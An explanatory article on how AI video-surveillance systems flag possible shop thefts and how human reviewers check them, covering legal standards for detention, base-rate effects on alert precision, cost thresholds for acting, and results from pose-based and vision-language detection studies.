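# Human oversight of AI theft alerts in video surveillance

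## How a theft alert is produced and checked

Shops, railway stations and cities use software that analyses surveillance video and alerts staff when it detects a possible theft or other incident. Each alert directs staff to a camera view, a clip or a matched face to check. Many alerts are wrong or useless, so most of these systems depend on human oversight, meaning that someone judges the alert before anyone stops or questions the person on the screen. This reviewer may be a shopkeeper at the till, a guard with a phone, or an employee in another building.

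The software exists because there are too few people to watch the cameras. SNCF, the French national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (Comité d'évaluation, 2025), an official assessment of a trial of camera software around the 2024 Olympic Games. A small shop with four cameras has the same problem. The screen usually stands beside the till, and a shopkeeper with other work to do cannot keep looking at it, as the French deputy Midy told the National Assembly's law committee when he presented a bill to legalise theft detection in shops (*Rapport sur la proposition de loi*, 2026). He said 2,000 to 3,000 French shops were already using such software, although the law did not fully allow it.

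### From camera to confrontation

Suppose a shopper takes a bottle from a shelf and puts it inside her coat, in view of one of the shop's existing cameras. *How It Works*, the documentation for a loss-prevention package from the chip maker Intel, describes the steps between video and alert. While a person stands in a zone that the shop has marked as high-value, the software stores cropped images of that person. A first model locates points on the body and checks whether a hand is near the torso or a pocket. If not, the software stops processing that image. The remaining images go to a vision-language model (one that takes in pictures and answers in text), which classifies the person as concealing merchandise or not.

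Other products use other models, but a detector generally produces a score, which rises the more closely the images resemble the examples the model learned from. The score is not the probability that the shopper is a thief. The software raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold, which either the vendor or the shop chooses. Veesion, a French company that sells theft detection to shops, offers three presets called Essential, Moderate and Maximum, according to Spot AI's *Veesion review*. The review also mentions a "slightly suspicious" category for gestures too unclear to classify. Spot AI is a competitor, so its review deserves some caution.

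The system sends an alert once the score passes the threshold. SAN's *Stores test AI-powered shoplifting prediction software* reported that Veesion's alerts reach staff on phones, tablets or checkout terminals, and NDTV's *This AI tech catches shoplifters before they even steal anything* says they contain a video clip with some added details. Intel's package also copies the relevant images into a separate evidence store for each alert. Another edition of Intel's *How It Works* says a shop can set the software to merge repeated alerts from one zone or one visit, so that a single shopper does not trigger several messages.

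A reviewer then checks the alert. In the French Olympic trial, according to the data protection authority CNIL, authorised agents checked each alert and accepted or rejected it before deciding what to do and whether to call anyone. A railway control room can split these jobs between an operator at a screen and a patrol on the platform. In a small shop, one person does all of them, probably while serving customers.

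Shops' responses to an alert vary widely, and most fall well short of an arrest. Midy, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that a shopkeeper who has seen a doubtful gesture usually just makes sure the customer goes through the till, because shopkeepers do not want trouble in their shops. Nobody measured this. Jean-François Coulomme, an opponent in the same debate, argued that the software would put shopkeepers in the front line of confrontations. British police advice in NBCC's *Theft from shops crime prevention* favours the even milder approach of greeting people, making eye contact and offering a basket. An honest customer takes this as good service, while a thief may take it as a sign that staff are paying attention. Queensland Police remind shops that they have no legal right to search a bag and that a customer who refuses a search commits no offence. SCR's *Detaining shoplifters*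 (2023) treats detention as a trade-off that may favour a seller of a few expensive items but may not favour a budget supermarket.

The last step is the official record, which may not mention the software. During the Olympic trial, an alert showed SNCF staff that someone had entered a closed tunnel. The video operator looked at the live picture, established the offence from it and sent a railway security team. The official report of the offence named the operator but not the algorithm, because, the Comité d'évaluation explained, a human had made the finding. The report fairly described who decided, but someone who read only the report could not learn that an alert had started the matter. The law behind the trial required a separate register of what staff did about alerts, and the bill that Midy's committee adopted in January 2026 would require shops to keep a register of the alerts themselves.

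### What each kind of detection measures

Behaviour detection flags movements thought to indicate theft and does not identify anyone. Benoît Koenig, a co-founder of Veesion, said in a remark that SAN repeated that the algorithm "just cares about how your body parts move over time". According to Veesion, its system detects only the gestures on a fixed list. Putting a product into clothing, a personal bag or a backpack always counts, and a shop can add gestures that involve a shopping bag or a baby stroller. The system may therefore miss a person who openly walks out with an armful of steaks. The list also includes ambiguous conduct. According to Veesion's *What actions are detected by an intelligent shoplifting prevention solution*, a product held close to the body "without any certainty of concealment" may produce an alert so that staff can verify it.

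Checkout detection compares what a camera captures at the till with what the customer scanned. Security Today's *French supermarket trials POS machines with cameras to detect thefts* reported that an Intermarché supermarket in the Var, in the south of France, pointed cameras at customers' hands as they scanned and bagged each item. The system looks for an item that went into the bag without a matching scan. The customer may be stealing or may have missed the barcode by mistake, and the alert is the same in both cases. Checkout detection has one advantage over the aisle camera because it operates at the point of payment, where the customer can still pay for a missed item.

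Watchlist matching uses facial recognition to compare a shopper's face with stored images of people whom staff reported after earlier incidents. The software converts each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar the sets are. CNIL calls the technology imperfect and notes that error rates can vary with gender and skin colour. Even a correct match only establishes that a person on the list has come in. The alert can come as the shopper enters, before they have touched anything, and its usefulness depends on whether the original report was right. The French rules for the Olympic trial excluded facial recognition, and the shop bill does too.

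### The gap between a visible act and a theft

Software can extract a movement, a mismatch or a resemblance from pixels, but theft also depends on a person's state of mind. For England and Wales, the UK Parliament's *Theft Act 1968* defines a thief as someone who dishonestly appropriates another's property "with the intention of permanently depriving the other of it". The Crown Prosecution Service's *Theft Act Offences*, which is guidance for prosecutors, gives the courts' two-stage test for dishonesty. The first stage is to establish what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, and the second is to decide whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. A clip of a hand and a coat pocket is relevant to both stages but does not settle either.

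The definition of theft does not mention payment. Any assumption of an owner's rights can count as appropriation, so a shopper who means to steal may commit the offence in the aisle, and under the Act a person who is willing to pay can still be dishonest. Non-payment matters as evidence of intent. A shopper who pockets a bottle and means to pay looks the same on camera as one who means to steal it, until she either takes it out at the till or walks past the last one. The London Security College teaches guards that seeing a customer put an item in a bag does not confirm theft, because some people carry items that way before paying.

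Whether hiding goods is itself unlawful depends on the jurisdiction. It can be in New Hampshire, which has an offence of wilful concealment that appears in the Town of Salem's *Merchants Guide to Handling Shoplifting and Related Offenses*. A concealment detector comes closer to measuring that offence than to measuring theft, although "wilful" still refers to a state of mind.

Shops dealt with this gap long before they had software, and their answer was a rule about what a guard must have seen. Charles Sennewald and John Christman, who ran security at two American department-store chains, developed it in the late 1970s, according to Baillie (2013), in *IAPSC issues updated best practice for detaining shoplifting suspects*. The International Association of Professional Security Consultants (IAPSC) adopted it in 1999. The text in SecurityInfoWatch's *IAPSC Best Practice* (2011) allows a detention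 only under these conditions:

- The guard personally saw the suspect approach the merchandise, since people sometimes bring goods in with them.
- The guard personally saw the suspect select, take possession of or conceal the item.
- The guard kept the suspect in view from that point until he or she had passed the last checkout without paying.
- The stop takes place outside the store, and the guard immediately investigates any claim of innocence.

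If the guard loses sight of the suspect, or the suspect gets rid of the item, the guard gives up on that offence but may keep watching in case of another. The rule is strict because a suspect can drop the item behind a display in the seconds when nobody is looking. British guards learn nearly the same rule under the name ASCONE. Human Focus' *How ASCONE Can Prevent Shoplifting & Avoid Wrongful Arrests* lists its elements as approach, selection, conceal or carry, unbroken observation, non-payment and exit.

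The six-step standard is professional, not legal. Crime Doctor's *Shoplifting Probable Cause* notes that most American states do not require all six steps. Merchants follow them largely to reduce claims of false arrest. The standard is also hard to meet, because crowds, shelving and thieves' own behavior make unbroken observation rare, according to the trade magazine Professional Security.

An alert for concealment covers one step of the standard and perhaps part of another, so the reviewer starts partway through the incident. If a guard opens the clip forty seconds after the gesture, no person was watching during that time, and under the rule as written in 1999 that gap would be enough to rule out a stop. Cameras may help to fill the gap. The update that Baillie reported covers their use as an aid to constant observation, so a reviewer could plausibly go back through the footage before anyone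 acts, but this takes up time that the alert was supposed to save. Veesion's sales text goes straight from the alert to the guard's chance to "apprehend the thief before he flees", which labels the customer a thief before anyone has checked whether she paid.

### Counting errors

The terms for errors come from a cross-tabulation. The invented figures below describe 1,000 shopping visits, in 40 of which a shopper conceals an item.

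| | An item was concealed | No item was concealed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 30 true positives | 20 false positives |
| **No alert** | 10 misses | 940 true negatives |

A true positive is an alert for an event that happened, and a false positive is an alert for one that did not. A miss, or false negative, is an event that the system should have flagged but did not. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that produce an alert. If a system raises 50 alerts, 30 of them correct, and misses 10 events, its precision is 60% (30 out of 50) and its recall is 75% (30 out of 40). Both figures are needed to judge a system, since one that raised an alert for every visitor would have perfect recall.

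The alert threshold trades precision against recall. Suppose the shop raises it, and the software produces 22 correct alerts and 6 false ones. Precision rises to 79%, but recall falls to 55% because the software misses 18 concealments instead of 10. Precision falls as concealments become rarer, even if the software stays the same.

Precision depends on which event counts as a true positive. The table counts concealments, so 30 of the 50 alerts are true positives and precision is 60%. If 12 of those 30 shoppers go on to pay, only 18 of the 50 alerts concerned someone who left with unpaid goods, and counting only those gives the same software a precision of 36%.

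The Comité d'évaluation distinguished two kinds of false positive in railway stations and on the streets. A technical false positive is a software error, such as an alert for a person in a forbidden zone when nobody is there. An operational false positive is an alert for a real event that matches the settings but doesn't interest the operator. The committee's example is an alert for authorised maintenance staff on the tracks, when the software was set to flag people there.

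In its other example, a suitcase stands alone on the screen for a minute and the software raises an alert for an abandoned object, although the owner is standing next to it, just outside the frame. The committee still said that detection had worked and that there was no harm in asking an operator to check. A shopper who puts a bottle in her own bag and later pays for it is closer to this example than to the one with the maintenance crew. She did put the bottle in her bag, and only someone who looked beyond the clip could learn that this was harmless.

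Technical errors require a better model or camera position, while operational errors require a decision about what deserves attention. For abandoned objects, SNCF decided that a bucket, a broom or anything else with visible contents was not relevant, but that luggage, opaque rubbish bags and gas cylinders might be. Operators can also set a minimum interval between alerts so that one repair crew does not generate dozens, but a long interval may cause the system to miss a real incident.

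Misses are the hardest of the four cells to fill in. To count them, people have to watch all the video and compare what they find with what the software flagged, and the committee found that this rarely happened. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site, the software had detected two police patrols entering a detection zone. Nobody had asked whether it had missed other patrols until the committee requested a check, which confirmed that there were only those two. This check is harder in a shop, which has no log of thefts to compare with the alerts. A stock count can show that bottles are missing, but not when they went missing or whether a camera had them in view.

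### Who decides what

Engineers and regulators commonly distinguish three degrees of human involvement. With a "human in the loop", a person must approve each action before it happens. With a "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. In the third, the system acts with nobody involved.

In a shop, a person should approve any decision to approach a customer, detain her, call the police or ban her. The French bill that Midy's committee adopted reflects this principle. It allows the software only to draw attention to an event, and it bars decisions about an individual based on the software's output alone. A person should also approve adding a face to a watchlist, because every later match depends on that entry.

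The middle arrangement suits self-checkout. If a till pauses because the camera and scanner records don't match, the software has already acted on the customer by the time an attendant arrives to release the till or look in the bag. A gate that stays closed until staff open it works the same way. An honest customer who missed a barcode loses a minute and suffers some embarrassment, which is presumably why a shop might accept this arrangement here but not for a detention.

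Other steps are automatic. The software compares each face with the list, merges repeated alerts, stores the images and, at some tills, could show a message asking the customer to scan an item again. It also skips every scene that scores below the threshold, so no reviewer sees those scenes. Even when a shop requires human approval for every confrontation, the software and whoever set the threshold still determine which shoppers a person will consider.

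## Why most alerts about rare events are false

Most of a theft detector's alerts can be false even if it rarely flags honest shoppers, because shops have far more honest visitors than thieves. Wrongly flagging a small share of the honest visitors can produce more alerts than correctly flagging most of the thieves. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same problem in cars. They argued that collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false alarm rate will mostly give false warnings.

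### The calculation

Precision can be calculated from recall (r), the base rate (b), and the false positive rate (f). The base rate is the share of all visits that involve a theft, and the false positive rate is the share of honest visits that produce an alert. The false positive rate can be very different from the share of alerts that are false, although the two are easy to confuse.

Among n visits there are nb thefts, and nbr of them produce alerts. The n(1 − b) honest visits produce another n(1 − b)f alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts removes n:

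precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how likely something is once a piece of evidence has come in.

In an illustrative example, a shop has 2,000 visits a day, 1% of which involve theft. Its software flags 80% of thefts and 5% of honest visits. Each day it flags 16 of the 20 thefts and 99 of the 1,980 honest visits. Staff therefore get 115 alerts, and precision, the share of alerts that are true, is 14%. If only 0.2% of visits involve theft, the same software produces about 3 true alerts and 100 false ones, and precision drops to 3%.

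The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any alert, the odds that a visit involves theft are 1 to 99. An alert is 16 times as likely on a visit with a theft as on an honest one (80% divided by 5%), so after an alert the odds are 16 to 99. That is a 14% probability of theft, the same result. The alert makes theft about 14 times as probable as before, but the shopper is still probably honest.

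Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed this problem in software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. Software that flagged all 20 could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems much more than the detection rate does. The same is true in the imaginary shop, where perfect recall would raise precision from 14% to only 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 24%.

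Good software can easily have a 5% false positive rate per visit, because each visit gives it many chances to be wrong. Suppose it scores a scene every 12 seconds during a ten-minute visit, and each of the 50 scores has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alert. If those chances are independent, about 5% of honest visits will produce at least one alert, even though the vendor could truthfully say that the software is right about 99.9% of honest scenes.

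### How many shop visits involve theft

Police and shop records mostly cover thefts that somebody noticed, so a few researchers have instead picked shoppers as they came in and watched them until they left.

Buckle and Farrington (1984), in *Observational Study of Shoplifting*, had two observers watch 503 randomly chosen shoppers in a small department store in south-east England. Nine shoppers (1.8%) took something without paying, and the store's detectives caught none of them. *Measuring Shoplifting by Systematic Observation* (Buckle and Farrington, 1994) repeated the study in Bedford and counted six thieves among 502 customers (1.2%). Both rates are imprecise because the observers saw so few thefts. The 95% confidence intervals are about 0.8% to 3.4% for the first store and 0.4% to 2.6% for the second.

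Observers also miss thefts. Rosenbaum, Baumer and colleagues (1980), in *Phase I Assessment of Shoplifting and Employee Theft Programs*, sent pairs of students to follow 262 shoppers in an American department store, and estimated that between 7% and 8% of customers stole something. To test the students, the researchers had confederates stage 24 thefts. The students were certain of only 7 and considered another 6 probable or possible. They had about 12 hours of training, so the English observers may have done better. If they did not, the English rates would need to be roughly doubled.

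The highest estimate comes from *Who Actually Steals?* (Dabney, Hollinger and Dugan, 2004), in which researchers used closed-circuit television to watch 1,365 shoppers in a suburban American drug store over a year and saw 8.5% of them steal. But in a later conference paper, Dabney, Dugan and colleagues wrote that changes made mid-study to save money had compromised the random selection of shoppers. If observers began to choose more people who looked suspicious, 8.5% is too high.

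National totals point to a much lower rate. Retailers' answers in the British Retail Consortium's *Crime survey report 2025* (2025), scaled up to the whole UK industry, give 20.4 million customer thefts in the year to August 2024. The consortium's *High interest rates push shoppers from credit to debit cards* gives 20.4 billion retail transactions for 2024. That is one theft per thousand transactions, or 0.1%. But many visits end without a purchase, so this is not a rate per visit, and the theft total probably omits thefts that nobody noticed.

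Totals for shop theft vary widely. The British Retail Consortium revised its questions for the *BRC Crime Report 2026* (2026), and the new total was 5.5 million detected thefts, according to Brian Sims of *Security Matters*. Convenience Store (2026) reported an estimate of 5.8 million for convenience stores alone. Police recorded 529,994 shoplifting offences in the year to June 2025, according to the British Retail Consortium's *Shop theft rising ONS data shows*. The largest of these counts is about eleven times the smallest, and most of that gap is probably due to differences in what each body counts.

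The two English studies seem the most reliable guide, because they chose shoppers at random and somebody watched each one. But they are small, more than thirty years old, and come from two modest department stores, so the example's base rate of 1% is only a reasonable guess. With the example's error rates, precision would be about 2% at a base rate of 0.1% and 60% at a base rate of 8.5%. True alerts outnumber false ones once the base rate passes about 6%, so if the American figures were right for some shop, most of its alerts could be true.

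Research gives little support for trying to raise the base rate by watching only people whose age or appearance makes them seem likely to steal. Theft was most common among people over 55 in Buckle and Farrington's first store and among those aged 17 to 25 in Bedford. Dabney and colleagues found that behaviour predicted theft more reliably than demographics did, and that the people security staff caught did not match the people who stole. A shop can raise the base rate more safely by pointing the software at the goods thieves prefer, as Intel's high-value zones do.

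### What a reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer checks all 115 alerts, passing 90% of the true ones and rejecting 90% of the false ones. About 14 true alerts and 10 false ones remain, so precision rises from 14% to 59%. The software had already missed four of the 20 thefts, and the reviewer wrongly rejects one or two more, so recall falls from 80% to 72%.

The table applies the same error rates to other base rates, again for 2,000 visits a day.

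| Base rate | Precision of alerts | Precision after review | Thieves passed on | Honest shoppers passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| 0.2% | 3% | 22% | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 14% | 59% | 14.4 | 9.9 |
| 1.8% | 23% | 73% | 25.9 | 9.8 |
| 8.5% | 60% | 93% | 122.4 | 9.2 |

The last column hardly changes, so a shop with many thieves can report high precision and still pass on alerts about almost as many honest customers as a shop with hardly any. Precision is the right figure for judging a single alert, but it doesn't show how many honest customers these alerts affect each day.

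A precision of 95% is a demanding target. At a base rate of 1%, 14.4 true alerts survive review, so no more than 0.76 false ones can survive with them. The reviewer would have to pass at most about 0.8% of the 99 false alerts while still passing 90% of the true ones. Experiments would have to show whether real reviewers come close to this.

### When the reviewer and the software make the same mistake

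The figure of 59% assumes that the reviewer rejects 90% of false alerts. That rate would be too optimistic if it was measured on ordinary clips of honest shoppers, because the software has already removed those clips. The honest shoppers who remain are the ones the software flagged as thieves, and many of them will look like thieves to a person too.

Suppose that in 33 of the 99 false alerts, the shopper did put goods in her own bag but paid for them later. The clip ends before she pays, so it looks just like a theft, and the reviewer passes 90% of these clips, the same share as for real thefts. That lets through about 30 honest shoppers, and about 7 more get through from the other 66 false alerts. The reviewer now passes on about 36 honest shoppers a day instead of 10, and precision after review is 28% instead of 59%.

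More skill at judging clips would barely improve precision. Even if the reviewer rejected all of the other 66 false alerts, precision would be only 33%. If all 99 false alerts looked exactly like theft, the reviewer would pass 90% of all alerts, true or false, and precision would stay at 14%, the same as without review.

The same limit applies to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer's errors were independent of the first's, precision in the original example would rise from 59% to 93%. With the 33 misleading clips, a second reviewer who watches the same footage raises precision only from 28% to 32%.

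A reviewer can judge an alert better with evidence that the software did not have, such as the view from another camera or the record from the till. The reviewer needs to know whether the shopper paid for the item in the clip, because seeing her pay for something else does not clear her. Most of the shoplifters in Buckle and Farrington's studies also bought something, possibly to allay suspicion.

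### When acting on an alert is worthwhile

Whether 59% is good enough depends on what staff do next. Let p be the probability that the person on the screen is stealing. If staff act, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_false, where c_false is the cost of acting against an honest person. If they do nothing, the expected cost is p × c_miss, where c_miss is the cost of letting a theft go. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is then worthwhile when p × c_miss is at least (1 − p) × c_false, which rearranges to:

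p ≥ c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

Elkan (2001) derived a more general form of this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. He pointed out that it can be rational to act as though the less likely possibility were true. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate because approving a fraudulent one would cost so much. Accusing a shopper is the reverse case, because a false accusation does more harm than a missed theft.

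If a wrongful accusation costs £500 and a missed theft costs £25, the probability of theft must exceed 500/525, or about 95%, for an accusation to prevent more harm than it causes on average. The reviewed alerts fall far short of that threshold. A shop that accused all 24 people each day would do nearly £5,000 of harm to honest customers to prevent £360 of theft.

Both costs are debatable. The British Retail Consortium's 2025 survey put the average theft at £106, which would lower the threshold to 83%. That average may be too high here, because the thieves Buckle and Farrington watched generally took small, cheap items. The £500 is harder to defend or dispute, because much of it represents humiliation. Elkan allows for non-monetary costs, but his formula doesn't specify whose costs to include. A shop that counted only its own lost business, say £50, would set the threshold at 67% and leave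 the customer to bear the rest of the cost.

Confronting a real thief can also be expensive, because thieves sometimes fight back. In the same survey, the British Retail Consortium named stopping a suspected thief as a common trigger for attacks on staff. It also cited Scottish police figures in which an estimated 43% of recorded crimes against retail workers involved someone staff had confronted for shoplifting. If confronting a real thief costs an average of £15 in risk to staff, the threshold rises from 95% to 98%. If it costs more than the theft itself, then on Elkan's analysis the shop should never confront anyone, however likely the theft, and some shops may already follow that policy.

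Offering help has its own threshold. If walking over to a customer costs £1 of staff time and deters half of the thieves who would otherwise take £25 of goods, the expected saving is £12.50 × p, where p is the alert's precision. The offer is therefore worthwhile when p is above 8%. At a base rate of 1%, even unreviewed alerts meet this threshold, with a precision of 14%. At a base rate of 0.2% they fall below it, and the shop would spend more on staff time than it saved in stock.

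In the 1980 American study, store security wrongly suspected one of the student observers of shoplifting, a false positive that did him almost no harm. Security staff began to watch him while he was following a shopper around the store. Several employees asked if they could help him, but nobody from security stopped or questioned him.

### Finding the real error rates

A shop needs a probability to apply any of these thresholds, but the software supplies only a score. Even a score that behaved like a probability in development may be wrong in the shop, because developers often increase the share of rare events in their examples. The software in the example has a precision of 94% on a test collection in which half the clips show theft, but only 14% in the shop, where theft occurs in 1% of visits. Elkan proved a formula for converting one figure into the other, which holds only if thieves and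 honest shoppers each behave the same way in the collection as in the shop.

The 80% and 5% in the example are invented, so the calculation doesn't show the real error rates. Axelsson admitted that the probabilities in his own paper were subjective. Counting alerts doesn't show the real rates either. Software that flags 16 of 20 thefts and 99 honest shoppers would produce 115 alerts from 2,000 visits, but so would software that flags only 4 of the thefts and 111 honest shoppers.

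A shop that investigates each alert properly can learn the software's precision and, since almost all visits are honest, work out the false positive rate fairly closely. Recall is harder to learn because it depends on the thefts the software missed. A method that Farrington, Bowen and colleagues used in *An Experiment on the Prevention of Shoplifting* could help. They counted specified items every day and compared the number missing with the number that had left the shelves legitimately, for instance through sales. Suppose a shop did this for a week on one shelf in full view of a camera and found 20 bottles unaccounted for, of which the software had caught the theft of five. Staff theft and stocking errors might explain some of the other 15, but the shop would have good reason to doubt a claimed recall of 80%.

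## Tests of theft detection on recorded video

Missed thefts are easier to count on recorded video than in a working shop, but footage of real thefts is hard to get. Most public collections available before 2025 show actors. *Exploring Pose-Based Anomaly Detection for Retail Security* (Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which boys hid items in four prearranged ways in front of a single camera.

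The same group, at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, has published three studies that use real thefts from an American shop. The detection systems in all three use only people's body movements.

### From video to score

Pose-based detection starts by reducing each person to a moving stick figure. In the Charlotte studies, one program draws a box around every person in a frame, and a second tracks each person from one frame to the next. A third locates 17 points on each body, such as the wrists, elbows and hips. The detector receives only the coordinates of those points, so it never processes a face or skin colour.

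The detector then learns what ordinary shopping looks like from footage without thefts, so the researchers don't need to collect thousands of examples of theft, which is rare. After training, the detector scores each new stretch of movement by how far it differs from the movement in that footage.

Detectors compute that score in different ways. STG-NF, a general-purpose model that the group tested, estimates how probable a sequence of poses would be among normal shoppers and treats improbable sequences as suspicious. Shopformer, which the group built for shops, compresses a sequence of poses into a compact code, reconstructs that code, and uses the average squared difference between the code and its reconstruction as the score. Because Shopformer was trained only on normal movement, it should reconstruct unusual movement badly and give it a high score.

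Both methods measure how unusual a movement is, so they can also flag honest people who move in unusual ways. STG-NF wrongly flagged a shopper who took a phone out of a pocket and used it. The 17 points do not include anything the person is holding, so the software could not tell a phone from a bottle. A reviewer who watched the clip could probably have told them apart at once, so a human check should be good at removing this kind of false positive.

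### Three studies of one shop

The first study introduced PoseLift, a collection of 155 videos from six cameras. Real thefts appear in 43 of the videos, with the thieves putting goods into pockets and bags or hiding them under shirts, jackets and trousers. Rashvand and colleagues tested three existing detectors on PoseLift, and STG-NF had the highest AUC-ROC. In *Shopformer*, Rashvand, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues (2025) then tested their own model on the same 43 thefts.

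The third study, *From Offline to Periodic Adaptation for Pose-Based Shoplifting Detection* (Yao, Rashvand and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. Its dataset, RetailS, includes ten consecutive days of normal shopping recorded on six cameras, apparently in the same shop. It also includes 53 real thefts, which the shop's security team supplied from two years of recordings, and another 898 that researchers acted out in front of 15 shelves.

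The table lists the detector with the highest AUC-ROC in each test. For RetailS, the scores come from a detector that the researchers trained once and did not update.

| Test | Thefts | Detector | AUC-ROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoseLift | 43 real | STG-NF | 67.5% | 84.1% |
| PoseLift | 43 real | Shopformer | 69.2% | 44.5% |
| RetailS | 53 real | STG-NF | 63.2% | 38.4% |
| RetailS | 898 staged | STG-NF | 87.2% | 86.6% |

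AUC-ROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of theft frames caught against the share of normal frames flagged, as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen theft frame gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal frame. Guessing gives 50%. Shopformer gets 69%, so it scores the normal frame as more suspicious in nearly one pair in three.

AUC-PR is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. It is roughly the average of the precision measured each time the threshold drops enough to catch one more theft. Guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the share of the footage that shows theft. A score of 45% would therefore be excellent where theft is rare, but it is close to guessing on PoseLift, where 40% of the test frames show theft.

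### Why a high AUC-ROC can go with low precision

Suppose a test contains 10,000 clips, of which 10 show a theft. The software ranks the clips by suspicion, and the 10 thefts come immediately after the 500 most suspicious honest clips. Each theft ranks above 9,490 of the 9,990 honest clips, so AUC-ROC is 95%. But to catch all 10, a shop would have to accept 510 alerts, and precision would be 2%. AUC-PR would be about 1%.

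If the test now has 9,990 thefts and 9,990 honest clips, and the thefts again rank just below the top 500 honest ones, AUC-ROC is still 95%. But precision with every theft caught rises to 95%, and AUC-PR rises to about 85%. The software is no better at telling thefts from honest clips. By Bayes' rule, precision rises because thefts make up a larger share of the clips. The mix of clips in the Charlotte tests is much closer to this even split than to the mix in a shop.

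Some of the published AUC-PR figures also do not fit the published frame counts. In the RetailS test on real thefts, 44% of the frames show theft, so guessing would give an AUC-PR of about 44%. The reported AUC-PR is 38%, which is worse than guessing, but the AUC-ROC from the same test is 63%, which is better than guessing and implies an AUC-PR of at least 46% with that mix of frames. For STG-NF on PoseLift, the reported AUC-PR of 84% is too high, because an AUC-ROC of 67% allows no more than about 79%. Perhaps the researchers scored a different mix of frames from the one they listed, or treated normal frames as the target in some calculations. The AUC-ROC figures seem safer to compare.

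### Frames and incidents

The scores in the table are based on frames, but a shop cares about incidents. The real thefts in RetailS average about 36 frames each, or 2.4 seconds at the cameras' 15 frames a second. Software that flags half the frames in every theft has a recall of 50% by frames and 100% by incidents. Software that flags every frame in half the thefts and none in the rest has a recall of 50% by either measure. A frame score cannot distinguish the two, although the first would be far more useful.

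*From Frames to Events* (2026) tested STG-NF and two similar detectors on four general surveillance collections and found a large gap between their frame scores and event scores. Further processing of the flagged frames did not close the gap. Good frame scores are therefore weak evidence that a detector will produce one sensible alert per theft.

Estimating the number of alerts from a frame-level error rate requires an assumption about how the software groups frames. Shopformer has an equal error rate of 38%, so at one threshold it misses 38% of theft frames and flags 38% of normal ones. The RetailS cameras recorded nearly 20 million normal frames in ten days, or about 333,000 per camera per day. If Shopformer flagged 38% of those, it would flag about 126,000 per camera per day. If the software grouped the flagged frames into unbroken one-minute alerts, it would raise about 140 false alerts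 per camera per day, or about 840 if each alert lasted ten seconds.

A shop would choose a higher threshold than that one and accept more misses, but the equal error rate does not show how many more. The estimate is also rough because PoseLift's test set has only 2,221 frames of normal shopping, or about two and a half minutes of video.

In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of general surveillance detectors, the median detector produced about 31,931 false alarms an hour at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames. This figure appears to count every wrongly flagged frame as an alarm, at ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. If so, the alarm would be on almost 90% of the time, which would make it useless to a guard even if he didn't receive a separate message for each frame.

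### Drift and retraining on site

STG-NF's AUC-ROC was 87% on the staged thefts in RetailS and 63% on the real ones. Yao and colleagues attribute this gap to drift, which is a change in the footage after the software is trained. A moved shelf may hide people's hands, someone may knock a camera to a new angle, or customers in winter coats may put their hands in their pockets more often. These changes can push honest shoppers' scores past a threshold that used to work for the shop.

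Drift may not explain the whole gap. The researchers staged their thefts in the same shop, and acting could account for part of the difference. They spread the staged thefts evenly across five hiding methods, while real thieves most often hid goods in their trousers. People acting out a theft may also move more obviously than people who are afraid of getting caught.

More footage of normal shopping did not help much. When the group trained STG-NF on RetailS, which has over 370 times as many normal frames as PoseLift, the model's AUC-ROC on real thefts rose only from 61.4% to 63.2%.

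Retraining on site is meant to let the software adapt to changes in the shop. In the 2026 study, the current model scores incoming video and stores the frames that look normal. After half a day or a full day, the system retrains the model on the stored frames, mixed with some known theft frames at a ratio of nine to one, and sends the updated model back to the cameras. Nobody has to label the new footage, but if the model misses a common way of stealing, it stores those thefts as normal frames, and the next version may learn to treat them as ordinary shopping. The known theft frames should limit this, as should the fixed threshold, which stops the system from gradually loosening its standard for what counts as normal.

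The retrained detectors beat the fixed ones in 91.6% of evaluations. This is the share of comparisons they won, probably 11 out of 12, not their accuracy. An improvement from 63% to 64% would count as a win, just as an improvement from 63% to 90% would. Half-day updates worked better than daily ones. Resetting the threshold after every update raised the AUC scores by a further 1% to 2% but made the false positive rate fluctuate, so a reviewer might get few alerts in the morning and a great many in the afternoon.

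The experiment covered ten days of updates, too short a period to include a change of season. Its results suggest that frequent retraining can improve accuracy somewhat, but they don't show that retraining can handle a new layout or the first cold week of the year.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can analyze the merchandise that a pose-based detector ignores, and a shop can specify in ordinary words what it should look for. In *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models*, Yagersew (2026) tested this approach on 169 staged clips for Paza AI, the company developing the product. Qwen3.6-Plus was used to determine whether someone had concealed an item, based on five still frames from each clip. It flagged 51 of 86 thefts and 6 of 83 normal clips, for a precision of 89.5%.

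Half the clips in the test show theft, though, and if only one in 100 did, precision would be about 8%. The false positive rate of 7% is also uncertain, because 6 out of 83 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 15%. Yagersew argues that recall was low because thefts happened between the five frames, and that a live system would miss fewer because it would pick its frames around a suspicious movement. This is plausible, but Yagersew did not test it.

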